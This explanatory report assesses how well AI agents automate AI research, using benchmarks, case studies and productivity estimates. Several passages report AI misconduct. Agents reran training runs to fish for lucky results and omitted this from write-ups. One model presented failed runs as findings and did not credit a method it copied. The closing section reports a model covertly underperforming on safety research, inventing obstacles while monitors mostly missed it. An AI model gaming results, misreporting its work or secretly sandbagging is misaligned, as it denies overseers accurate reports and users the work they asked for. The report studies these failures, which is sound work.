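This counts against the idea that agents succeed by trying a bit of everything. It does not rule out brute force, because every run had 100 experiments and the study could not show what happens with ten or 1,000. The link with early improvement is also partly automatic, since an agent keeps whatever it gains early on. The study had no human participants, so it does not show how a good researcher would have used the 100 experiments.

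Four tests could separate good choices from sheer volume.

| Test | If agents choose experiments well | If volume does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Give people and agents the same number of experiments | Agents keep their lead | People catch up or win |
| Hide earlier results from the agents | Their scores fall a lot | Their scores barely change |
| Pick at random from the agents' own list of ideas | Their scores fall a lot | Their scores barely change |
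| Have agents forecast each result before the run | The forecasts are usually right | The forecasts are little better than chance |

Researchers have run parts of the first two. The August study comes closest to comparing people and agents on an equal number of experiments, with one idea per person, and the best human ideas were competitive with many of the agents'. In the same study, the improvement on flattery was 23% when agents could read one another's results in a forum and 17% when the forum was removed. That suggests the agents learn from earlier experiments, but the study included only one run with the forum and one without, and every agent could still see its own results.

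Choosing experiments well matters little when they are quick and cheap. An Anthropic team that can test 150 methods in two days doesn't need each one to be a wise choice. Good choices matter a great deal when experiments are slow and expensive. If one training run took a week and a company could afford only one at a time, 150 attempts would take almost three years, while a researcher who needed five good guesses would finish in five weeks.

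## Choosing what to investigate and judging the results

The agents in these studies of experiment design could eventually tell from a score whether an experiment had been worth running. Researchers usually have to choose experiments without such a score. In its June essay, Anthropic tried to measure this kind of choice by testing one decision at a time.

### Anthropic's next-step test

The test uses real sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing.

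1. Anthropic picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, meaning a direction that sent the session off course for a while.
2. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next.
3. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better next step.

The judge preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

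The choice of moments explains much of this difference. At a detour, the researcher has chosen poorly, so a model can win with any reasonable suggestion. To see how large the effect can be, suppose a researcher picks a good next step 80% of the time, and the judge picks at random when both suggestions are good or both are bad.

| Moments in the test | Win rate of a model that picks well 80% of the time | Win rate of a model that picks well 40% of the time |
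|---|---|---|
| All moments | 50% | 30% |
| Only those where the researcher chose badly | 90% | 70% |
| Only those where the researcher chose well | 40% | 20% |

The model in the last column is half as likely as the researcher to choose well, but it wins 70% of the detours and 20% of the strong moments, which is close to what Anthropic found. Anthropic's actual results may have a different explanation, since detours probably happen at difficult moments, when models also do worse than usual. Still, a model could win 64% of detours and have much worse judgement than the researcher.

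The 20% figure is biased against the models for the same reason. A model as good as the researcher would win less than half the time on moments when the researcher chose well. Anthropic also doesn't say how the judge handled ties. If ties counted against the model, it would lose whenever it suggested exactly what the researcher did.

Combining the two figures doesn't solve the problem. If every decision were either a detour or a strong move, Mythos Preview would win overall only if more than about 68% of decisions were detours (assuming the 20% figure applies to it). But many decisions are neither, and Anthropic didn't test those. A fair comparison would pick moments at random, regardless of how they turned out.

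A fair comparison would also need a different way of judging. The judge knew how the researcher's step had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. That makes the suggestion look more attractive if the researcher's step failed and riskier if it succeeded. The researchers had also been working with Claude, so their choices don't measure unaided human judgement.

Anthropic acknowledges that the detour test doesn't compare people and models on equal terms. It uses the researcher's choice as a baseline for comparing models with one another, and the test is much better suited to that. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice in about 66 of the 129 moments, and Mythos Preview did so in about 83. This is reasonable evidence that newer models give better advice when a session is going wrong. A researcher who suspects a dead end could benefit from that advice even if the model would make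 worse decisions on its own.

### Bugs that experts needed days to solve

Debugging a research project takes more judgement than speeding up a program, but less than choosing what to study. OpenAI tests its models on 41 real bugs that took experts hours to days to solve. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of them (78%).

Someone looking for a bug has to think of possible causes, decide which to check first and recognise when the evidence is strong enough. But the goal is clear from the start, and they can usually confirm a diagnosis by fixing the fault.

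The result is impressive, and it suggests that a team could save a lot of expert time by giving such bugs to the model first. It doesn't show that the model is better than the experts at debugging, because the test includes only bugs that people solved. The model failed on nine of them, and it had no chance to solve bugs that the experts couldn't.

In OpenAI's test, somebody has also already noticed that something is wrong. GPT-6 Astra missed its own mistake when Epoch AI asked it to run a small pilot experiment on other models. Hong and colleagues report that it set those models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It might well have found the cause quickly if someone had asked why those runs were empty. This is only one incident, but it shows why a high score on known bugs doesn't guarantee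 that a model will correctly judge which results to trust.

### Inventing a method and reporting the result

Agents can also misreport results that they know are weak. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which an agent has to invent a post-training method that improves on a strong existing one. The agent has 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compares the agent's gain with that of a method from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

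Two of the models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task, Epoch put the figure at 15%. This gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't help.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from different points in training). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that these mechanisms did little or were based on existing work.

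This makes the agents' work less useful than one would expect from the scores, because a researcher would have to check every result before relying on it. The scoring exploits in the earlier speed tests also made checking necessary, but a program could catch many of them. It takes someone who knows the field to work out that a method isn't new or that its gain is noise.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method, which it didn't acknowledge, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate run, Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the published result, so the agents had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

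### Two research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports two case studies in which the agents had no number to improve. A team led from Princeton University took the central question from each of two papers and asked an agent to answer it. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't have memorised the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agent wrote as if it were a conference submission.

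One project was about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was to design a way for models that make predictions from tables to detect when new data differ from the data they were built for. For each project, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate credit for GPUs and full web access.

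The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, sent drafts to outside AI reviewing tools and produced finished papers. People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for clearer writing. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction before the experiments, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

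However, the papers were poor. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the one on personas 2 out of 6, a rejection, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the other 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. Africa found the choice of methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Nguyen's main objection was that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

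Agents that reviewed the papers raised many of the same points. Each agent could send its draft to a second agent, which saw only the paper and a conference review form.

| Project | Human expert's criticism | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits seem hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personas | The measure of a trait is weak and may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
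| Personas | The writing is dense and hedged | One passage "argues with hypothetical reviewers" |
| Detecting changed data | A few failures don't show that nothing works | Six failed statistics don't show that there is no advantage |
| Detecting changed data | The paper adds little to earlier work | The result mostly confirms what people already believed |

The experts and the AI reviews differed mainly in how much weight they gave these problems. The experts treated the choice of data as a fundamental flaw, while the AI reviews listed it alongside many small complaints. The agents' own reviewer usually returned a "Weak Reject", which makes a paper sound closer to acceptance than the experts thought it was.

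The agents also made poor use of the criticism. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, but neither agent started again with better data or a different approach. They narrowed their claims and added caveats instead. When one of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave that opinion too much weight, even though the other reviews were much harsher.

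Both papers in the case studies were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate as the AI reviewer. The case studies therefore can't establish that models are already good judges of research and only need to learn to act on their judgements. Testing whether the AI reviewer can recognise good research would require giving it strong papers as well as weak ones.

### Giving up on ideas too early

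Both experts found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The problems began when the agents tested them. On the personas project, the agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the other project, the agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours and then spent most of the remaining time building a case that no approach would work.

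Many of the experiments behind these decisions were underpowered, meaning too small to detect a real effect reliably. Suppose a new method really raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. An agent tests the old and new methods on separate sets of examples and drops the new one unless the improvement is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Examples for each method | Chance of detecting the improvement | Chance of dropping a method that works |
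|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 92% |
| 500 | 43% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 6% |

If an agent tested six methods like this on 50 examples each, and all six worked, it would still have about a 60% chance of rejecting every one. It could then report its results honestly in a paper and wrongly conclude that none of the methods worked. An experienced researcher would be more likely to ask whether the test was large enough before giving up on the idea.

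The agents could have run larger tests, since both spent less than half of their $3,000. When the team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, the agent instead spent most of its budget trying different hypotheses. It had little left when it began to test its best idea on a larger scale, and it ran out in just over two days. However, it found and used real data that had changed over time, while Opus 4.8 had mostly made artificial changes to its data.

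The agents reported their results more honestly here than in Epoch's test. The Princeton-led team found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments, and the agents dropped appealing claims when the evidence went against them. GPT-5.6 Sol also reported a negative result, although it had left its reruns out of its write-up for Epoch. One possible reason is that Epoch asked for a higher number, which an agent can get by luck, while this project asked for a paper that reviewers would accept. The prompts and harnesses also differed, so this is only a guess.

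The two rejections don't show that a person would have done better in the same time. The papers' authors had months and used far more computing, and nobody gave another researcher six days and $3,000. The researchers argue that more time wouldn't have helped much, because the agents left resources unused and the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. This argument is convincing for Opus 4.8, but less so for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of money.

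The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The core team, which includes Narayanan, acknowledges that some members' well-known doubts that runaway self-improvement is near could have influenced the study. Bias may have lowered the scores, but only a large bias could have turned an acceptance into a 1 or a 2. A larger concern is that the study covers only two questions and that both models already have stronger successors.

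### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch has tested newer models on work that its employees do regularly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff grade each result by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

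In November, Hong published results for six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task, although two Claude models reached the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general ability. The index is therefore a poor guide to which model would be more useful at Epoch.

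A model can have an average score of 82% and still pass no tasks, because it must meet every requirement of a task to pass. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one (real requirements are unlikely to be independent). It would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. If its chance on each requirement rose to 97%, it would meet all of them 54% of the time. Models could therefore go from failing nearly every task to passing many of them without a dramatic rise in their average score.

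Hong and colleagues warn against treating a score of 65% as 65% of the way to automation, because the remaining requirements may be harder. In October, for example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

The November faults were similar. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. That preference would make a model a poor judge of when to stop revising, since it might accept a first draft that an Epoch researcher would send back.

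It also raises doubts about Anthropic's next-step test, where Claude judged suggestions by Claude. Anthropic included the 127 strong moments partly to check whether the judge was biased towards Claude's suggestions, and the low win rate on those moments shows that it didn't simply favour them. A smaller bias could still have raised both win rates. Human judges who didn't know which suggestion came from the model would be a better check.

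Epoch's choice of tasks makes the headline result sound more absolute than it is. By October, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will be ones that models fail. Epoch's standards also partly reflect its house style, which a skilled researcher from elsewhere would have to learn too.

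These results may date quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Experts can still measure them by grading work by hand, but this takes much more of their time than automatic scoring.

### Plans for the laboratory

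Anthropic reported similar weaknesses in biology in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It described cases where the model fell short of skilled researchers. In these cases, its original ideas were weak, its plans were too optimistic, and it made too little allowance for the constraints of a real laboratory.

Mythos 5.1 beat most people on Dyno's RNA test, so a general lack of skill in biology is unlikely to be the explanation. Unlike that test, planning a laboratory project requires judging how long each step will take, how likely it is to fail, and what equipment and staff are available.

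Small errors in those judgements compound. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with an 80% chance of working, and has to restart if any step fails. Each attempt has about a 33% chance of working. A planner who thinks each step has a 95% chance will estimate that chance at 77%. If each attempt takes a month, the planner will expect to need about five or six weeks on average, when the true average is about three months.

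## Which results carry over to other research work

Claude Mythos 5.1 did well on the RNA test but was not a good planner of laboratory work. Knowing what two tasks have in common helps in judging what a superhuman score on one implies about performance on the other.

### Features of the tasks where models win

Five features are common among the tasks where models have beaten strong human results. Each has exceptions, so the table pairs a case that fits each feature with one that doesn't.

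| Feature | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic score that is hard to fool | OpenAI's system won AtCoder's world final, where hidden inputs decided the ranking | No model beat the human record in Prime Intellect's offline optimiser experiment, despite its strict score |
| Feedback in minutes | Agents can time a new kernel and check its output almost at once | Mythos 5.1 passed the 90th percentile of people at RNA prediction with no feedback from the scorer |
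| Cheap repeated attempts | Anthropic's agents overtook the best human safety ideas after trying roughly two dozen methods | Most of OpenAI's October mathematics results came from a single prompt |
| Headroom | Mythos 5's training speedup fell from about 70x to 8x when it started from optimised code | NVIDIA's agent beat attention kernels that experts had spent months improving |
| Familiar material | Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first hiring puzzle in a deliberately strange programming language | An expert found the central construction in the Unique Games proof completely new |

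Two of the exceptions are weaker than they look, because quick feedback and repeated attempts probably still helped within the run. In the RNA test, a model could set aside some of the measured sequences and score its own predictions on them. A model working from a single prompt can also try and drop many approaches before it answers, and Claude wrote 14 million tokens while developing its 3-SAT method.

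The exceptions for headroom and familiar material are more convincing. Models can win when there is little room for improvement or when little of the material is familiar, although having little room for improvement limits the margin. They beat NVIDIA's own attention kernel by at most 3.5%.

A reliable score comes closest to being a requirement for superhuman research results. It is hard to find such a result without one, although the optimiser experiment shows that a score isn't enough. This pattern could partly be an artefact, since nobody can establish that a result is superhuman without some way of scoring it. But experts can also grade work by hand, and when Epoch's staff did so, none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task.

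METR came to a similar view after testing Mythos 5.1 before its release. In its assessment, which Anthropic published in the model's system card, METR calls the model especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous measure of success and plentiful feedback. The model did particularly well on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. It was below expert level on the two tasks that needed the most judgement, a test of conceptual arguments and writing a report on open-ended research.

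### Three grades of inference

When an AI gets a good result, its skill may carry over to other tasks, or the thing it made may work elsewhere. The maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun doubted that the agents' tweaks would help other models. But an agent that can find tweaks for one model can probably find different ones for another, so its skill could still carry over.

For skill, the strength of the inference depends on how far the new task is from the old one.

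| Inference | Strength | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| To new instances of the same task | Strong | A good average doesn't guarantee success on any one instance |
| To similar tasks with a different score | Moderate | The new score may reward something the model is bad at |
| To whole projects | Weak | Somebody has to choose the goal, judge the evidence and decide when to stop |

Earlier results are a good guide to the success rate on new instances of the same task, provided that the new problems resemble the old ones. Amazon's kernel system was slower than the baseline on only two of 209 problems, so a company could reasonably expect it to speed up the next kernel. OpenAI's mathematics model fully solved only about 6% of its problems, so it is unlikely to prove any particular theorem.

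Success on one task may not carry over to a similar task that is scored differently. In the post-training tests, the model that GPT-5.6 Sol trained beat the official version at using software tools but did far worse on open-ended requests. The methods that agents find can be uneven too. Anthropic's best weak-to-strong method worked about half as well on coding as on mathematics. It makes sense to try a successful agent on a similar task, but researchers should measure its performance again.

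In a small experiment at Anthropic, two models with similar test scores performed differently on a whole project. Claude Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, including the RNA test. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one.

Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. In one of its two runs, an early version of Opus 5 stopped trying to tell the two proteins apart and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours. Both times it got stuck building elaborate checks on its own work. The bounded tests had shown little of this behavior, perhaps because they gave the model less opportunity for it.

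Three runs on one project are too few to tell how often this happens, and Mythos 5's success shows that a model can finish such a project. Newer Opus models may also have stopped doing this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, reports that Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on a 24-hour protein-design test, close to Mythos 5.2's 85.1%.

METR thinks Mythos 5.1 probably can't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks, because much AI research provides less feedback than the tests do, and getting that feedback takes more resources. Researchers often have to predict what will work before they can justify trying it.

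### Substitution and doubling at Anthropic

A research team's output is another way to judge whether these skills carry over. Anthropic considers its models to have automated AI research to a dangerous degree if either of two criteria is met.

- **Substitution:** the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost.
- **Doubling:** AI progress speeds up dramatically because of automated research. Anthropic looks for a doubling that lasts and that AI caused.

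In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 met neither. On substitution, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model, which did "not seem close" to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. Staff found that the model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, failed to verify important claims or ignored key instructions. It sometimes kept repeating an action that wasn't working.

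These faults matter less when a program scores the work. A timer will show within seconds that a model's kernel isn't as fast as reported, but a researcher may not find out for weeks that a hypothesis reported as ruled out is still open.

Anthropic also uses an internal test called CoBench. A model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and messages from some past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model compares its answer with the real cause. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mowshowitz gives the scores from August in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

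| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| "Model 2", which Anthropic keeps for internal use | 62.8% |

CoBench leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, so these scores understate how many of the company's everyday problems the models can diagnose. But a model could pass the 85% bar and still be bad at choosing what to work on, because somebody had already noticed and solved every problem in the test. Passing therefore wouldn't confirm substitution, although falling short would rule it out.

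Anthropic's evidence on doubling is harder for outsiders to assess. The company combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability. The index jumped with Mythos Preview and has since risen at about its earlier rate, so Anthropic interprets the jump as a one-off gain. Anthropic also measures how much AI speeds up its own research, but it has redacted many of those measures. It says the measures show no sustained doubling, but that it would struggle to detect very recent acceleration.

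In its August risk report, Anthropic was less confident of this conclusion for Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic had also seen early signs of possible acceleration.

METR's November 2026 assessment found that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, which seems to contradict Anthropic's view. Both could be right, because the speedup may not last or extend to other work, and AI may not have caused it. Mowshowitz finds it hard to reconcile Anthropic's steady trend line with how much AI already seems to help. He considers the possibility that progress is getting harder at the same time, but calls that explanation a stretch.

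Even a confirmed doubling would be far smaller than the acceleration that most worries Anthropic, which treats a doubling as an early warning. Its August report describes a scenario in which automated research compounds until AI development gains the equivalent of 1,000 to 10 billion times the resources within a year.

### What the staff survey measured

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or what the question meant. METR also suspects the answers were too high.

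If researchers really produce four times as much, it is surprising that progress hasn't come closer to doubling. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, discusses this puzzle and proposes a stricter measure. The measure is how much faster every employee would have to do everything without AI, including meetings and thinking, for Anthropic to find that speedup as useful as its AI tools.

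Redwood's best guess for this figure was about 1.55x, with low confidence. It also believed well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

Redwood then estimates how faster staff would affect AI progress. If staff work L times as fast and have C times as much computing for experiments, research speeds up by

L^0.55 × C^0.45

Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to bigger training runs, so making staff faster speeds up only the research part. The table holds computing power fixed. The 4x and 5.3x rows are Redwood's, and the other rows apply the same formula.

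| Speed of the staff | Speed of research | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.27x | 1.18x |
| 4x | about 2.15x | about 1.75x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2x |
| 40x | 7.6x | 5.4x |

On these numbers, a true 4x gain would have brought Anthropic most of the way to its doubling criterion by April. But the company estimated that doubling progress would take about ten times the gain it had observed, or roughly 40x. Redwood thinks a 40x gain would much more than double progress, though it trusts its formula less for such large increases.

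The exponents are also uncertain. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and across that range a 4x gain in staff speed would multiply AI progress by 1.3 to 2.1. The formula is therefore too rough to estimate how fast Anthropic is moving. But it shows that the survey figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own estimate if "4x output" means that staff work four times as fast.

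The most likely explanation is that a team can produce much more without making much more progress if the extra work has little value. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of software errors. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes were worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

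### Measured and estimated gains

Developers have misjudged their own gains before. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without. Bachel and Malina report in *Nobody Will Work Without AI Now. Nobody Can Estimate Anything Either* that AI made the developers 19% slower, but they estimated afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

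METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that the data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Developers who gain the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably understates the gain.

For some of the original developers, METR estimated a speedup of about 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% speedup to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

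Workers' own estimates are much higher. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with 1.3 times a year earlier. METR warned that such answers may not reflect reality. They are also estimates of value, whereas the trial timed individual tasks, so error doesn't explain the whole gap between 18% and a doubling.

All of these figures predate Claude Fable 5. On METR's fixed research task, people using Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6, but that is only one task.

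### Amdahl's law

A large gain on one part of a job can still leave the whole job only a little faster. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the size of the effect. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole goes faster by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of a 100-hour project goes 52 times as fast, that half takes about one hour. The other half still takes 50 hours, so the whole project goes 1.96 times as fast. The table gives other combinations.

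| Share of the work that speeds up | That share goes 4x as fast | It goes 52x as fast | It takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.3x | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Half | 1.6x | 1.96x | 2x |
| 80% | 2.5x | 4.6x | 5x |
| 90% | 3.1x | 8.5x | 10x |

Over much of this range, the share of the work that is sped up matters more than the size of the speedup. Making 80% of the work four times as fast helps more than making half of it 52 times as fast. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging are about a third of software engineering (the first row), while Anthropic supposes that setting direction is less than a tenth of the work (the last row). At 52x, those two assumptions give overall gains of 1.5x and at least 8.5x. Much of the disagreement about the importance of these results is therefore about the share of work that is sped up.

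The 52x figure here is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that any large part of a researcher's work now takes 1/52 of the time.

The law also suggests one way to reconcile the staff survey with Redwood's guess. If staff were thinking mainly of tasks that AI speeds up fourfold, and those tasks make up 47% of their work, their work overall would go 1.55 times as fast.

Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit. Human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. Automation will also ease some of these bottlenecks. Claude now reviews every proposed code change, and the company found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

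Physical work is harder to speed up. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report found that physical bottlenecks had so far kept language models from shortening biotechnology development much. One person Anthropic interviewed estimated the gain in robotics research at about 10%.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If AI lets a team run experiments faster, the team will run more of them, and may learn things it would never have had time to find out. The law then understates the benefit. It overstates the benefit if AI creates new work, such as checking results that turn out to be wrong.

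### Gains on broader work

Models are also improving on work that no program can score. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The first three scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the rest from Anthropic's page on Fable 5.2.

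| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best model in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

This rise is the best evidence that models are also improving where a program can't check the answer. It is too large to be noise, but part of it comes from better harnesses, because the Center for AI Safety gave the newer models in its comparison stronger harnesses than the older ones had.

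The score may also have risen faster than the underlying skill. As with Epoch's tasks, a project counts toward the score only if the whole result is good enough, so small gains in reliability can turn many near misses into successes.

Freelance projects are broader than a speed test but narrower than research. The client has already decided what to make, and a professional has shown it can be done. Fable 5.2's score therefore suggests that models are getting better at producing finished work from a brief, which could help with much of what a research team does. It is weaker evidence that they can decide what the team should work on.

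### Ability that a model doesn't deliver

A model may also do worse in use than its test scores suggest because of how people describe the task. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report on its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as research on improving AI abilities, and about 10% when it described the work as safety research.

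The model did not say it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

A team that chose GPT-6 Astra for its benchmark scores could therefore get over a third less finished work on some safety projects, with no warning from the model. Opus 5 had trouble with protein design, but it seemed to be trying to do the job well, so more time or a better harness might have helped. Neither would necessarily help a model that holds back. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap between the two descriptions, so developers would have to repeat this comparison for each new model.
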